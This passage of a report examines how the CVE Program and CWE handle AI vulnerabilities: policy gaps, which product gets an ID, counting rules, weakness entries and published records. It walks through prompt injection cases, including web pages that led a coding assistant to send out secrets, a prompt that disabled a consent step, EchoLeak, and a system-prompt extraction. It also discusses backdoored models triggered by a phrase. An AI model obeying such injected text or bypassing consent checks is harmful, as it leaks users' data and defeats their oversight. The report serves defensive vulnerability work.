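Logic flaws are the hardest to fit to the definition because a CNA often cannot point to faulty code. It can recognise the flaw only by comparing what happened with what the product was supposed to allow, and few vendors of AI products state what the model must never do or whom it may act for.

In the Antigravity demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page led the coding assistant to send a user's code and access-key details to a service on its default list of approved destinations. One CNA could find an implicit policy that a web page must not direct the user's secrets to someone else, while another could conclude that the list allowed the transfer.

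Rule 4.1.3 on insecure default settings, which the CVE Program expanded in version 4.2.0, may help with this example. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if it allows direct exploitation. A default list that includes a service where an attacker can collect stolen data might qualify. But CNAs may decline if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. They also should not count a well-documented change made by an authorised user, such as turning off a confirmation step.

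Documentation can therefore make a CVE ID more or less likely, and a vendor that promises less may appear to have fewer vulnerabilities. If a vendor writes that its assistant never sends files without approval, a researcher can show that it did. If the vendor writes only that the assistant may follow malicious instructions and that users should be careful, it has described a risk without setting a rule, and it may also be able to argue that the behaviour is well known.

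Deciding who may direct the assistant is at least as hard. Suppose a colleague emails the user, "Please send the agenda to the whole team," and the assistant sends it. Then a stranger emails, "Please send the agenda to this address," and the assistant does that too. In each case, text in an incoming email led the assistant to send a message that the user did not write. Li and colleagues found that agents need to follow some outside instructions to finish ordinary tasks, so a vendor can't ban them all. The vendor has to decide whose requests the assistant may act on, and a CNA needs to know that decision before it can call the stranger's email an attack.

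The decision is much easier when the product enforces a clear rule. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, includes one that asks a person for consent before running Python code. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a record of a flaw in this tool, CVE-2026-78379, which was published on the day the new CVE rules took effect. An attacker could write a prompt that used a second tool to pass along a setting that turned off the consent step. The agent could then run the attacker's code on its host computer without approval. The product was supposed to ask first, so judging this flaw doesn't require agreement on how much freedom an agent should have. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5.

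A CNA can assign an ID even when no written policy exists, because an implicit policy is enough. However, the result then depends more on who is judging. The CVE Program lets CNAs decide for themselves whether a policy or claim was violated. When the CNA is also the vendor, the company judges whether its own product violated an unwritten policy.

Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule covers a finding that one does not. A researcher can dispute a refusal, and a Root can decide the matter if the flaw is already public, but the Root has to infer the same missing policy.

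### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance since 2024. On 12 June that year, the CVE Board, which approves the rules for CNAs, discussed setting up a temporary working group on AI and publishing a series of blog posts (CVE Program, 2024). By the Board's 21 August meeting, the programme had published the first post, and the AI Working Group was trying to define which AI problems fell within the programme's scope. In December, a Board member urged the programme to hurry, warning that outside organisations might otherwise shape that scope and make it inconsistent.

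The Working Group then found that its members gave different answers about when they would assign CVE IDs, including in specific cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". They give no figures and do not identify the cases that divided members, so we can't tell whether prompt injection was one of them. A general rule about security impact had not been enough to produce agreement, even among people with a particular interest in the subject.

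The Board had already agreed on 8 January to share the group's findings in a blog post. According to the CVE Program's minutes for that meeting, the group was also drafting a document on the programme's position, which would guide messages to CNAs once the Board reached a consensus. Members wanted to explain the reasoning early so that formal guidance would not come as a surprise.

The post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", appeared on 18 February 2025. CVE Program minutes from the next day describe it as part of a continuing discussion. The Working Group was collecting comments from CNAs and other AI groups. It was also working with the CWE team's AI group, whose new and revised weakness types could help with unclear cases.

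The Working Group next planned to review the first draft of a playbook on 12 May 2025, along with a proposal for AI tags on CVE Records, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from that spring. The Board discussed a draft on 1 October. According to the minutes of that meeting, the draft was guidance for organisations that release products with AI features, meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE IDs. It covered prompt injection and model deserialisation bugs, in which opening a saved model file can run code hidden inside it.

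The Working Group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models. This supports looking at what an injected instruction can reach. The Board also discussed the need for precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and there was broad support for publishing case studies on the CVE website. These could be especially useful for implicit policies, because CNAs could compare a new report with a decision that others had already explained.

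The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook by early October 2026. Version 4.2.0 of the rules lists other documents that CNAs may need, such as the policies on disputes and on products that vendors no longer support, but not the playbook. In April 2026, the CWE team cited the February 2025 blog post, not a playbook, on its page about AI weaknesses. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out a release elsewhere or under another title.

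In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed AI-related records from 2021 to 2025 and said it was unclear whether the CVE Program was ready to capture AI-related flaws adequately. AI has since added to the programme's workload as well. In July 2026, more than 700 people registered for a CVE Program (2026) forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Speakers discussed the growing number of reports, many of them duplicates or false positives, which leave CNAs less time for difficult judgements.

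CNAs could get more specific advice before the playbook is available, because the current rules allow each Root to give additional guidance to the CNAs it supervises. A Root could, for example, explain how to treat an injection that works only occasionally, or which policies to assume when an AI vendor has published none. CNAs under that Root would then have a common basis for their decisions, although another Root could advise its CNAs differently.

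## Does the identifier belong to the model, the application or the hosted service?

A CVE Record must name at least one affected product, and for most software the choice is easy. An AI product may combine one company's model with another company's application, and either may run on servers the customer never sees. A single attack can pass through all of them. Customers expect a fix from the company whose product the CNA names, and they check that product's version number, if it has one.

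### Four views of the model

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and software, describes a model as a file of numbers that other software has to load. It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through many queries. The database answers each query correctly, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker send them. NVIDIA argues that the application is likewise at fault when an attacker exploits a model.

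NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning a CVE ID to a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an ID to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. It regards memorised training data and susceptibility to jailbreaks as statistical properties of machine learning, so an ID would only repeat that models are open to a known type of attack. NVIDIA also excludes malicious code that runs when a program opens a model file. It attributes this problem to the file format or the loading software, because converting the file to a safer format removes the risk.

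The CVE Program's AI Working Group also emphasises applications, but it found that "most" issues arise there, which allows for exceptions. The group was still clarifying the differences between models, systems, architecture and parameters in early 2025, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 22 January.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA describe AI as "a type of software system" whose makers have the same security duties as other manufacturers. Spring later gave a talk titled "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon 2026, a conference on vulnerability management. If they are right, AI flaws need no separate regime, but this doesn't settle which component to name, since a model file can also be software. CWE cites both works and adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities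 involve weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that the CVE Program should cover more. It says the existing system assumes a flaw in code that a patch can remove, but an attacker can instead corrupt the data a model learns from, and the damage may stay hidden for a long time. It also objects that the programme catalogues vulnerabilities but not malicious components, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. Like Lai and Spring, the company would rather build on existing security practice than start again, because organisations already use the CVE system widely.

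### A poisoned model, an obedient model and an overpowered application

Suppose an attacker slips altered examples into the training data of a public coding model. The model works normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then it recommends a malicious software package. NVIDIA accepts that such a case may deserve a CVE ID, because the poisoned weights (the numbers the model learned) are a specific file that people can identify and replace. However, NVIDIA would often prefer supply-chain checks, such as records of where the data came from. Palo Alto Networks would want the model in the catalogue. On Lai and Spring's view, a CNA could treat the file like any other tampered software package.

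Rule 4.1.8 of the CVE rules already allows a CNA to treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, and the examples include backdoors and supply-chain compromises. Palo Alto Networks therefore overstates the gap when it describes backdoored models as outside the programme's scope. But 4.1.8 is optional, and rule 4.1.7 forbids CNAs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, which could exclude a model that its own developer built to be malicious. It is even less clear whether a poisoned dataset qualifies, because the CNA would first have to decide whether a dataset is a product.

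It is harder to decide where the identifier belongs when an ordinary model obeys injected text. There is no malicious component to list, and Palo Alto Networks does not discuss prompt injection. NVIDIA would send the report to the application's developer. The answer to NVIDIA's second question is less obvious than NVIDIA suggests, however, because some models in Gray Swan's competition resisted attacks far better than others. A customer could therefore reduce the risk by switching models. An attack success rate is still awkward to put in a CVE Record. No model resisted every attack, so a CNA would have no clear basis for listing one as affected and another as unaffected.

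The case for assigning the identifier to the model would be stronger if the fault were narrow and repeatable. For example, if one release obeyed any text that followed a particular marker and the next release did not, customers could identify the bad release and replace it, which is what NVIDIA wants an ID to help them do.

The third case is an email assistant that can read every mailbox in a company although its job requires only one. Under all four positions, the identifier belongs to the application here, because its developer can restrict the access whichever model it uses. Naming the application also helps administrators. GCVE's record for the GitLab flaw, for example, lists GitLab as the affected product, with fixes in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can compare those numbers with the installed version without knowing anything about the model.

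The application is therefore the better default for the identifier, because its developer can usually address the flaw and its customers can check whether they are affected. A model file should have its own identifier if someone has tampered with it or it has a fault specific to that file.

### How CNAs count vulnerabilities

After deciding that a vulnerability exists, a CNA has to decide how many there are, mainly by checking whether each problem can be fixed independently. Rule 4.1.9 recommends that CNAs consider this when they separate vulnerabilities, and 4.2.11 recommends a different ID for each independently fixable one. If a CNA cannot tell whether two problems are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID under 4.2.12.

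Rule 4.1.10 complicates the test by recommending that CNAs treat interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability. Its example is a buffer overflow that happens only when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it (an integer overflow). A programmer could sometimes stop the buffer overflow without fixing the integer overflow, but the CNA should still count one vulnerability.

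Rule 4.2.13 covers one flaw in several products. If the products share the vulnerable code, the CNA must not assign more than one ID. If they don't, or if the CNA is unsure, it should assign each product its own. When a CNA is unsure whether it has one bug or two, however, it assigns a single ID.

Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. An application that relies on a language model fits this description. The CVE Program sets out three outcomes:

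- If there is a secure way to use the functionality, the CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If there is no secure way to use it, the CNA must assign a single ID.
- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign a different ID to each known vulnerable implementation.

This makes sense for conventional software. If a protocol can be used safely, each developer who uses it unsafely has made a separate mistake. Otherwise, the mistake is in the protocol.

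### Is there a secure way to use a language model?

One can argue that developers have no secure way to use the model. According to the CWE entry on prompt injection, which GCVE reproduces, there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from others. If secure use requires a model that never obeys an attacker, no developer can achieve it, and every affected product would have to share one ID.

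That record would be difficult to use because it would need a long and growing list of products, and there would be no fixed version to recommend. A company checking its software against it might see the same permanent warning on most of its AI products. The warning would not distinguish an assistant with access to all the company's files from one with access to a single public website, unless someone assessed each product and marked the safe ones as unaffected. It is also unclear which CNA would own the record, because many companies make language models and an application can switch between them.

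CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for a shared ID for a widely used technology. The CVE rules cite it as an example of an outdated cryptographic algorithm. This weakens NVIDIA's argument that a problem common to all models cannot usefully have an ID. But developers can replace a weak algorithm with a stronger one, whereas they have no injection-proof model to switch to.

The argument for giving each product its own ID is that what an attacker can do depends on how the application uses the model. If a developer gives a model only public text, withholds tools and displays its answers as plain text, an attacker might still distort an answer but could not use the model to steal private data or send messages. More capable agents can also have controls outside the model, such as FIDES. On this reading, each product that lacks adequate controls has its own vulnerability and needs its own ID.

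"Functionality" can be defined broadly or narrowly. Producing text from a prompt has some secure uses, but reading emails from strangers while acting freely on private data may have none, given the trade-off that Li and colleagues found between security and usefulness. A CNA could therefore accept that language models have secure uses and still conclude that this narrower functionality has none.

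Separate IDs nevertheless fit the rule better. A shared ID applies only when there is "no option" for secure use, so one workable secure design rules it out, and a CNA that remains unsure should assign separate IDs. Existing records follow this pattern, with separate IDs for flaws involving prompt injection in Copilot, GitLab and Strands Agents Tools. GCVE lists an ordinary version range for Strands Agents Tools, which would make no sense in a record covering every product that uses a language model.

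### Counting an injection and a rendering fault

Suppose two companies sell email assistants that use the same model, but each company wrote its own display code. In both products, a stranger's email can inject instructions, and the chat window loads images from any web address. An attacker can therefore send out private data in an image's address, as in EchoLeak.

The number of IDs depends on whether the model is judged to have a secure use and whether the injection and the rendering fault count as separate vulnerabilities. The totals below come from applying the CVE rules to this invented example.

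| How the CNA treats the chain | If there is no secure way to use the model | If there is a secure way |
|---|---|---|
| Two vulnerabilities | Three IDs: one shared injection ID and a rendering ID for each product | Four IDs: an injection ID and a rendering ID for each product |
| One vulnerability | Two IDs, one for each product | Two IDs, one for each product |

There are good reasons to count two vulnerabilities. Either company can block remote images without making the model better at resisting injection. Each fault can also do harm without the other. An injected assistant might email the data, and a chat window that loads unsafe content could display something malicious from a shared conversation.

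But this leak needs both faults, so a CNA could apply 4.1.10 and count one vulnerability. The disagreement about secure use would then not affect the total. Blocking remote images would prevent the leak even if the model followed every instruction in the email, so there is a secure way to avoid this vulnerability.

Microsoft used one ID for the whole EchoLeak chain. A single ID is simple for readers, but it makes "fixed" ambiguous, because a company can close the route the data took and leave the model just as easy to inject. If someone finds another route later, rule 4.2.8 allows the CNA to treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. The CNA can then assign a new ID or use the existing one.

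Separate IDs would show which part the company had fixed, although the injection record might never list a complete fix. Under 4.1.14, the CNA should also explain how the IDs are related. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for better ways to represent such chains. He argued that a weakness can become more significant when combined with others.

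### When the model changes but the version does not

A version number normally identifies a fixed body of code. Suppose a company installs version 3.2 of an AI application on its own servers, and the application sends its prompts to a model that another company hosts. The host can replace the model without changing the application's version number. An attack that failed before the replacement might work afterward, or the reverse. A CVE record that lists version 3.2 as affected may therefore be correct only for the model the researcher tested.

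The CVE rules allow a more precise record. Rule 5.1.2 recommends identifying whatever is needed to distinguish the vulnerability, including versions, dates, components and features. A CNA could list the application's version, the model's release name and the dates of testing. It could also mark a suspected product as "unknown" if nobody has investigated it, and Rule 5.1.6 allows that status to be permanent.

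In the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), participants describe the "affected" field as perhaps the most critical part of a CVE record but also the most misunderstood, and report that CNAs use it inconsistently. A record that combines an application's version with a changing model would add to the confusion unless CNAs agreed where to put each detail.

A flaw in a service that exists only on the vendor's servers can have a CVE ID, even though customers have no version to check. According to the CVE Board (2024), Microsoft and then Google had started publishing records for cloud flaws that require no action from users but may still pose risks. Rule 5.1.11.1 requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" when every known product in a record exists only as a fully hosted service. The CNA must not use the tag if the flaw also affects products that customers run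 themselves.

Naming the model or the application can therefore determine whether a record gets the tag. In the version 3.2 example, a record that named only the hosted model would need the tag, but one that named the installed application could not have it. A security team that uses the tag to set aside flaws it cannot patch would treat the two records differently, even though both describe the same attack.

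### The ChatGPT record with a date for a version

CVE-2025-43714 concerns how ChatGPT displayed SVG images, which are written as text and can contain links and other web content. ChatGPT drew these images inside the conversation when it should have shown their code as plain text. Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT Vulnerability Malicious images* explains that this happened when someone reopened a chat or opened it through a public link. An attacker could therefore put deceptive content in a conversation and share it with a victim as part of a phishing attack.

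This is an unsafe rendering flaw in the application. A different model would not have fixed it, because the chat interface drew the SVG instead of showing it as text.

In MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), the vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a". Only the prose description identifies "The ChatGPT system through 2025-03-30", which gives a date in place of a version. The current rules allow a CNA to put required information in the description when no other part of the record supplies it. A person can understand the result, but a program that reads only the structured fields gets neither the product's name nor the date.

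The NVD later filled this gap by identifying the product as OpenAI's ChatGPT and entering "2025-03-30" as the last affected version, according to the data that GCVE (2025) reproduces. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats the date as the upper limit. The entry looks like an ordinary version range, but it has no starting point, so it covers every earlier form of ChatGPT, including any that predate the fault. A scanner that finds a ChatGPT app on a computer also cannot sensibly compare the app's version number with the date a website changed.

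The record doesn't show whether the date is when OpenAI fixed the flaw or only when the researcher last tested it. The difference matters to a company that wants to know whether its staff were exposed in April 2025.

The record also lacks the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. The rules' revision history lists no change to the tag requirement since version 4.0 in 2024, so the requirement probably applied when MITRE published the record in May 2025. ChatGPT's installable apps might be a reason to leave out the tag, but the description mentions only web browsers. If MITRE meant the website alone, the record should have had the tag.

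OpenAI could better supply the missing details because it can see when it introduced the fault, when it deployed a fix and whether all users received it at once. But MITRE assigned this ID, and OpenAI's policy, published six months later, is generally not to reserve CVE IDs for server-side issues. Records of such flaws may therefore continue to come from outsiders, who can report the day they saw a fault but not the build that contained it.

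## Which weakness category fits, and how have published records been classified?

A CVE Record should name the product and give the cause of the flaw, and CNAs normally give the cause by citing a CWE entry. The choice was easy for the SQL injection flaw in Configuration Manager because CWE-89 is the entry for SQL injection. A developer who sees that number knows to use parameterised queries.

### Causes, attacks and results

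A CWE entry describes a mistake in a product, not the attack that exploits it or the harm that follows. "Stolen data" is a harm, and a poor guide to a repair because dozens of different mistakes lead to it. "Prompt injection" is an attack and has the same drawback.

CNAs often blur these distinctions. A podcast described in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) covers common errors, such as choosing an entry that is too broad or one that MITRE discourages. MITRE advises looking for the underlying weakness and not just the impact. It calculates its list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from CNAs' choices, so poor choices distort the list.

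MITRE arranges weaknesses in four levels, from most general to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. It prefers base entries for CVE Records, and it labels each entry as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for use in those records.

### The entries written for AI

MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in November 2024. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's instructions. It is a base entry under command injection (CWE-77), and CNAs are allowed to use it. In the entry, MITRE describes "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". People can therefore agree that a prompt injection took place but disagree about whether CWE-1427 was the cause.

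CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers cases where a product uses a model it cannot directly control and fails to check that the output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy. Like the definition of a vulnerability, this category is hard to apply if the vendor never wrote the policy down.

MITRE published CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, quickly in July 2024, and discourages its use because the entry may change and people often misread it. The entry directs CNAs to older categories instead: code injection (CWE-94) if another component runs the output as code, improper encoding (CWE-116) if the product should have encoded the output, and command injection for most prompt injections. The command injection advice was still there in April 2025, five months after MITRE added CWE-1427, so a CNA could classify the same prompt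 injection differently depending on which entry it opened first.

MITRE also compares many prompt injection reports to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and later builds a query from it. In both cases, a component trusts text because it came from inside the product. On this view, the model only passes along the attacker's text, and the mistake is an ordinary one in the component that receives it.

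CWE-1039 is older and broader. MITRE wrote it in 2018 for systems that recognise images, sounds and other complex inputs, such as a car that misreads an altered road sign. The current version, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, also covers chatbots and automated cyber defence. It does not distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, so it is a confusing choice for either. It fits an injection filter better, since a filter is a recognition system and the attacker tries to make it misclassify text. MITRE allows CWE-1039 to be used only after careful review.

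The fourth AI entry, CWE-1434, covers unsafe model settings, such as a level of randomness that produces too many errors. In April 2026 MITRE grouped all four entries in a category, CWE-1446, which CNAs must not put in a CVE Record because categories only organise weaknesses. According to CWE, AI attacks are hard to separate from weaknesses partly because research concentrates on attacks and on how AI systems are built. CWE's AI Working Group has discussed the problem many times, and the projects that study weaknesses are at an early stage.

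CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, renamed categories "groupings" and added a way to record that two weaknesses overlap. That could suit AI flaws, because the CWE entries for them overlap a great deal.

### What it would mean to neutralise an email

In CWE, neutralising input means making it harmless before another component interprets it. For example, a website neutralises a visitor's comment by encoding the characters that have special meanings in HTML. These characters form a fixed set, so a tester can check that the website encodes every one.

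Ordinary language has no such set. "Please forward the contract to Dana" may be the user's own instruction, a line in a letter the user wants translated, or an attack. The words are the same in all three cases, but who wrote them and why differs. An application that deleted every request from incoming email would also delete text the user wanted the assistant to summarise.

MITRE's first example in CWE-1427 avoids this problem. A program takes two CWE numbers from the user and has a chatbot explain the difference between them. An attacker follows the second number with an instruction to write a pirate poem about a parrot. The program can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, since nobody can express an instruction in that form. This is neutralisation in the exact sense, but it works because the program needs so little from the user, whereas an email assistant has to accept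 whole emails.

In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt, and a user persuades it to reveal the token. MITRE's improved version tells the model to refuse requests for the token, which MITRE believes significantly reduces the risk. This is optimistic, because in the experiment with planted secrets, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is a much stronger defence and doesn't involve neutralising any input.

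MITRE's list of remedies has the same tension. MITRE rates input sanitisation as highly effective, but also says that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from others. The high rating is hard to justify for free text such as email, though it is reasonable for a field that should contain a number.

### The warning about indirect injection

MITRE tells CNAs to check that the flaw involves a failure to neutralise input while the application generates the prompt. In the same note, it warns that the root cause might be different if the problem is a jailbreak, or if the application built the prompt from outside material it had no good reason to trust, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The warning remained after the release of CWE 5.0, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

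The distinction is defensible. If a developer lets strangers' emails into a prompt alongside private documents, the mistake is arguably that decision, and careful formatting will not correct it. But the main text of CWE-1427 includes outside sources, such as material retrieved from the web, as potentially malicious input to the prompt, so a CNA could reasonably file an indirect injection there. MITRE does not name the entry to use instead.

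One candidate is CWE-349, "Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data". VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, assigned both CWE-349 and CWE-1427 to CVE-2026-123653, a flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix. A write-up linked from the record concerns running commands through a project's AGENTS.md file, where developers leave instructions for coding agents. Opening an attacker's project therefore gives the agent the attacker's instructions. CWE-349 points to the decision to trust that file, which is easier to change than the model's response to it.

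### One flaw under several entries

Besides the four AI entries, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* includes 13 general weaknesses that often occur in AI products. Among them are cross-site scripting (CWE-79), missing authorisation (CWE-862), server-side request forgery (CWE-918) and execution with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency". The list omits confused deputy (CWE-441), although David C regards language models as confused deputies by nature. It also omits information exposure (CWE-200), trust-boundary violation (CWE-501) and CWE-349.

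The classifications below are for a case like EchoLeak, in which a stranger uses an email to trick an assistant into leaking a private message through an image URL. They are interpretations, and a CNA could justify any of the first five.

| Entry | The mistake, on this reading | What the developer would fix |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, LLM prompting | The prompt presents the stranger's text so that the model takes it as an instruction | How the application filters and marks text in the prompt |
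| CWE-349, untrusted data with trusted data | The application accepts the stranger's email as if it were as reliable as the user's own material | Which sources may share a prompt |
| CWE-441, confused deputy | The assistant uses the user's authority on the stranger's behalf | Whose rights the application checks before it acts |
| CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | The assistant can read more mail than its task requires | What the assistant can open |
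| CWE-1426, AI output | The chat window loads an address that nobody checked | Which images and links the window displays |
| CWE-200, information exposure | None, because the entry describes only the result | Nothing in particular |

In the display fault, the browser only loads an image, as the chat window's designers intended. It runs no script, so cross-site scripting (CWE-79) is a poor fit. CWE-79 or CWE-116 would suit the ChatGPT flaw better, since ChatGPT rendered SVG code that it should have shown as text.

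Trust-boundary violation (CWE-501) has the opposite problem. It covers products that mix trusted and untrusted data in one structure. A prompt that contains both a developer's instructions and an outside email fits that description, but so does almost every prompt in an email assistant. The entry therefore would not help a defender tell a dangerous product from a well-protected one.

A record can list more than one weakness, and the record for this flaw probably should. A tester can confirm that the window blocks outside images or that the assistant can open only one mailbox, but nobody can confirm that a filter catches every possible instruction. If the CNA listed only CWE-1427, developers might spend their time on the repair they cannot finish, while listing only the display fault might lead readers to assume that the injection no longer worked.

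### The GitLab record

CVE-2024-3303, the flaw that exposed private issues in GitLab, has a fairly complete record by the usual standards. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), GitLab reserved the ID in April 2024, before CWE-1427 existed, and published the record on 13 February 2025 with CWE-1427 as the weakness. GitLab also used that weakness's name as the record's title.

The one-sentence description gives only the versions, the attack and its result. It does not identify the AI feature, where the attacker put the malicious text or what GitLab changed.

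In their CVSS ratings, GitLab and the NVD both indicated that the attacker needs an account and that another person must act for the attack to work. The attacker may therefore have planted text for someone else's AI session to read. If so, this was an indirect injection, and MITRE's warning applies. GitLab may still have been right to choose CWE-1427, but the mistake could also have been that the product combined an outsider's text with a private issue (CWE-349) or let the model's answer send data out (CWE-1426).

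GitLab's customers need to install the update whichever entry is correct. The classification matters more to developers of other products, who can't learn from this record which design to avoid.

On 6 August 2025 the NVD added its own weakness code, "NVD-CWE-noinfo", which means there was too little information to choose a CWE entry. Cybersecurity Help's *Input validation error in GitLab Enterprise Edition* (2025) uses CWE-20, improper input validation, which is so broad that it could describe many of the flaws in this field. From the same one-sentence public description, classifiers have thus chosen a specific entry, a very general entry and no entry, and the last is the easiest to defend on the description alone.

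The organisations also disagree about the harm. GitLab's rating of 6.4 includes a severe loss of integrity, although its description mentions only data theft. The NVD's rating of 5.7 includes none, as reproduced in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025).

### How CNAs have used the AI entries

CNAs have rarely used the AI entries. By mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 records under CWE-1427. One of the clearest fits is CVE-2026-126767 in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. A logged-in user could tell its chat assistant to ignore the developer's instructions and reveal the hidden system prompt, with no third party involved.

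Other records under CWE-1427 look more like misplaced trust in a file. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes CVE-2026-46580 in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from any project a user opened, and those templates could replace the agent's system prompt. The developer could address this by asking the user before loading the templates, without neutralising their contents.

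At least one listing looks like an error. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes CVE-2026-106020, a flaw in Johnson Controls software. According to its summary, an attacker who already has high privileges on the computer can exploit the order in which the software searches for files, so that it loads the attacker's file instead of the legitimate one. The summary describes nothing that involves a language model. Either the CNA or the tracker may have made the mistake.

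GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three records under CWE-1426, a category whose use is discouraged. Microsoft assigned it to a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, along with the general category for protection mechanism failure (CWE-693). The other two records are for Mattermost, a workplace chat product. In one of them, CVE-2025-31363, Mattermost did not restrict which servers the model could contact, so a prompt injection could extract data. CWE-1426 is a reasonable choice there, though the category for server-side request forgery might help a developer find the fix more directly.

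The remaining Mattermost record, CVE-2025-55074, is harder to explain. Users could find out when other people had read a channel because an AI plugin failed to enforce access permissions. Mattermost's description does not mention generated output, and missing authorisation would describe the fault better. Three records are too few for an error rate, but MITRE discouraged the entry because of this sort of misreading.

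CWE-1039 is just as rare. cve.yack.one's *Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations* also lists three records.

Searching by weakness category will therefore miss many relevant flaws. For example, a search for CWE-1427 alone is likely to miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injections, because Microsoft described it as command injection.

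### How many AI vulnerabilities are there?

Maugeri avoided this problem by classifying records from scratch. His study, presented in October 2025 at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, covered about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. He built an actor-critic system of several language-model agents, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted the CVEs into three classes: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial ones to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

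About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these, about 1.05% of the total, were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, the software that AI products are built from. Only 0.52% of the total, or about 670, were adversarial AI flaws, the class that includes prompt injection. Most of the recent effort to disclose these flaws dates from 2024 onward.

Because AI flaws are such a small part of the CVE list, these figures are very sensitive to classifier mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in 200 unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases and nearly double the total for that class. Validation against human experts' labels would therefore have to measure very low error rates and include enough AI flaws to be informative.

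Short descriptions also limit automated classification. A record like GitLab's includes the words "prompt injection" but little about the cause, and a vaguer description may not reveal that AI was involved. Maugeri recommends adding full advisories and related CWE entries, and using more advanced models. He also found that some attack types in NIST's taxonomy rarely appear among CVEs. Such flaws may be rare, few people may look for them, or CNAs may not consider them vulnerabilities.

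Other researchers began with a list of products. In *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes in the LLM Supply Chain*, Moia, Meneses and Sanz examined code libraries related to language models and found that more than 37% had at least one CVE. The security company Expel counted flaws by vendor in *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* and found that only 4.2% had evidence of exploitation.

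Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) uses a much narrower rule. The company searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and excluded secondary tools such as WordPress plugins with AI features. At the other extreme, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counts all "AI-related" CVEs, including those in agents and in servers for MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools.

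| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | CVEs that language-model agents judged relevant to AI | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Moia and colleagues | CVEs in 93 libraries | 2019 to 2024 | 719 |
| Expel | CVEs from 50 AI vendors | Up to publication | More than 1,250 |
| Girnus and colleagues | "AI-related" CVEs | 2025 | 2,130 |
| Fluency Security | CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024, then part of 2025 | 4, then 13 |
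| CIRCL | Records that cite CWE-1427 | Up to mid-November 2026 | 29 |

Most of the variation comes from what each source includes. Suppose a library for running models has a bug that lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder. Maugeri's system should count it as a supply-chain flaw, and Moia and colleagues would count it if the library was on their list. CWE-1427 doesn't cover it, because the attacker doesn't need to influence a prompt.

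The difference in period explains only part of the gap between the two counts. Girnus and colleagues report a 34.6% rise in 2025, which implies about 1,580 CVEs in 2024 and around 3,700 across the two years. That is well above Maugeri's figure for nearly five years. Either they define "AI-related" much more broadly or his system missed many flaws that they included.

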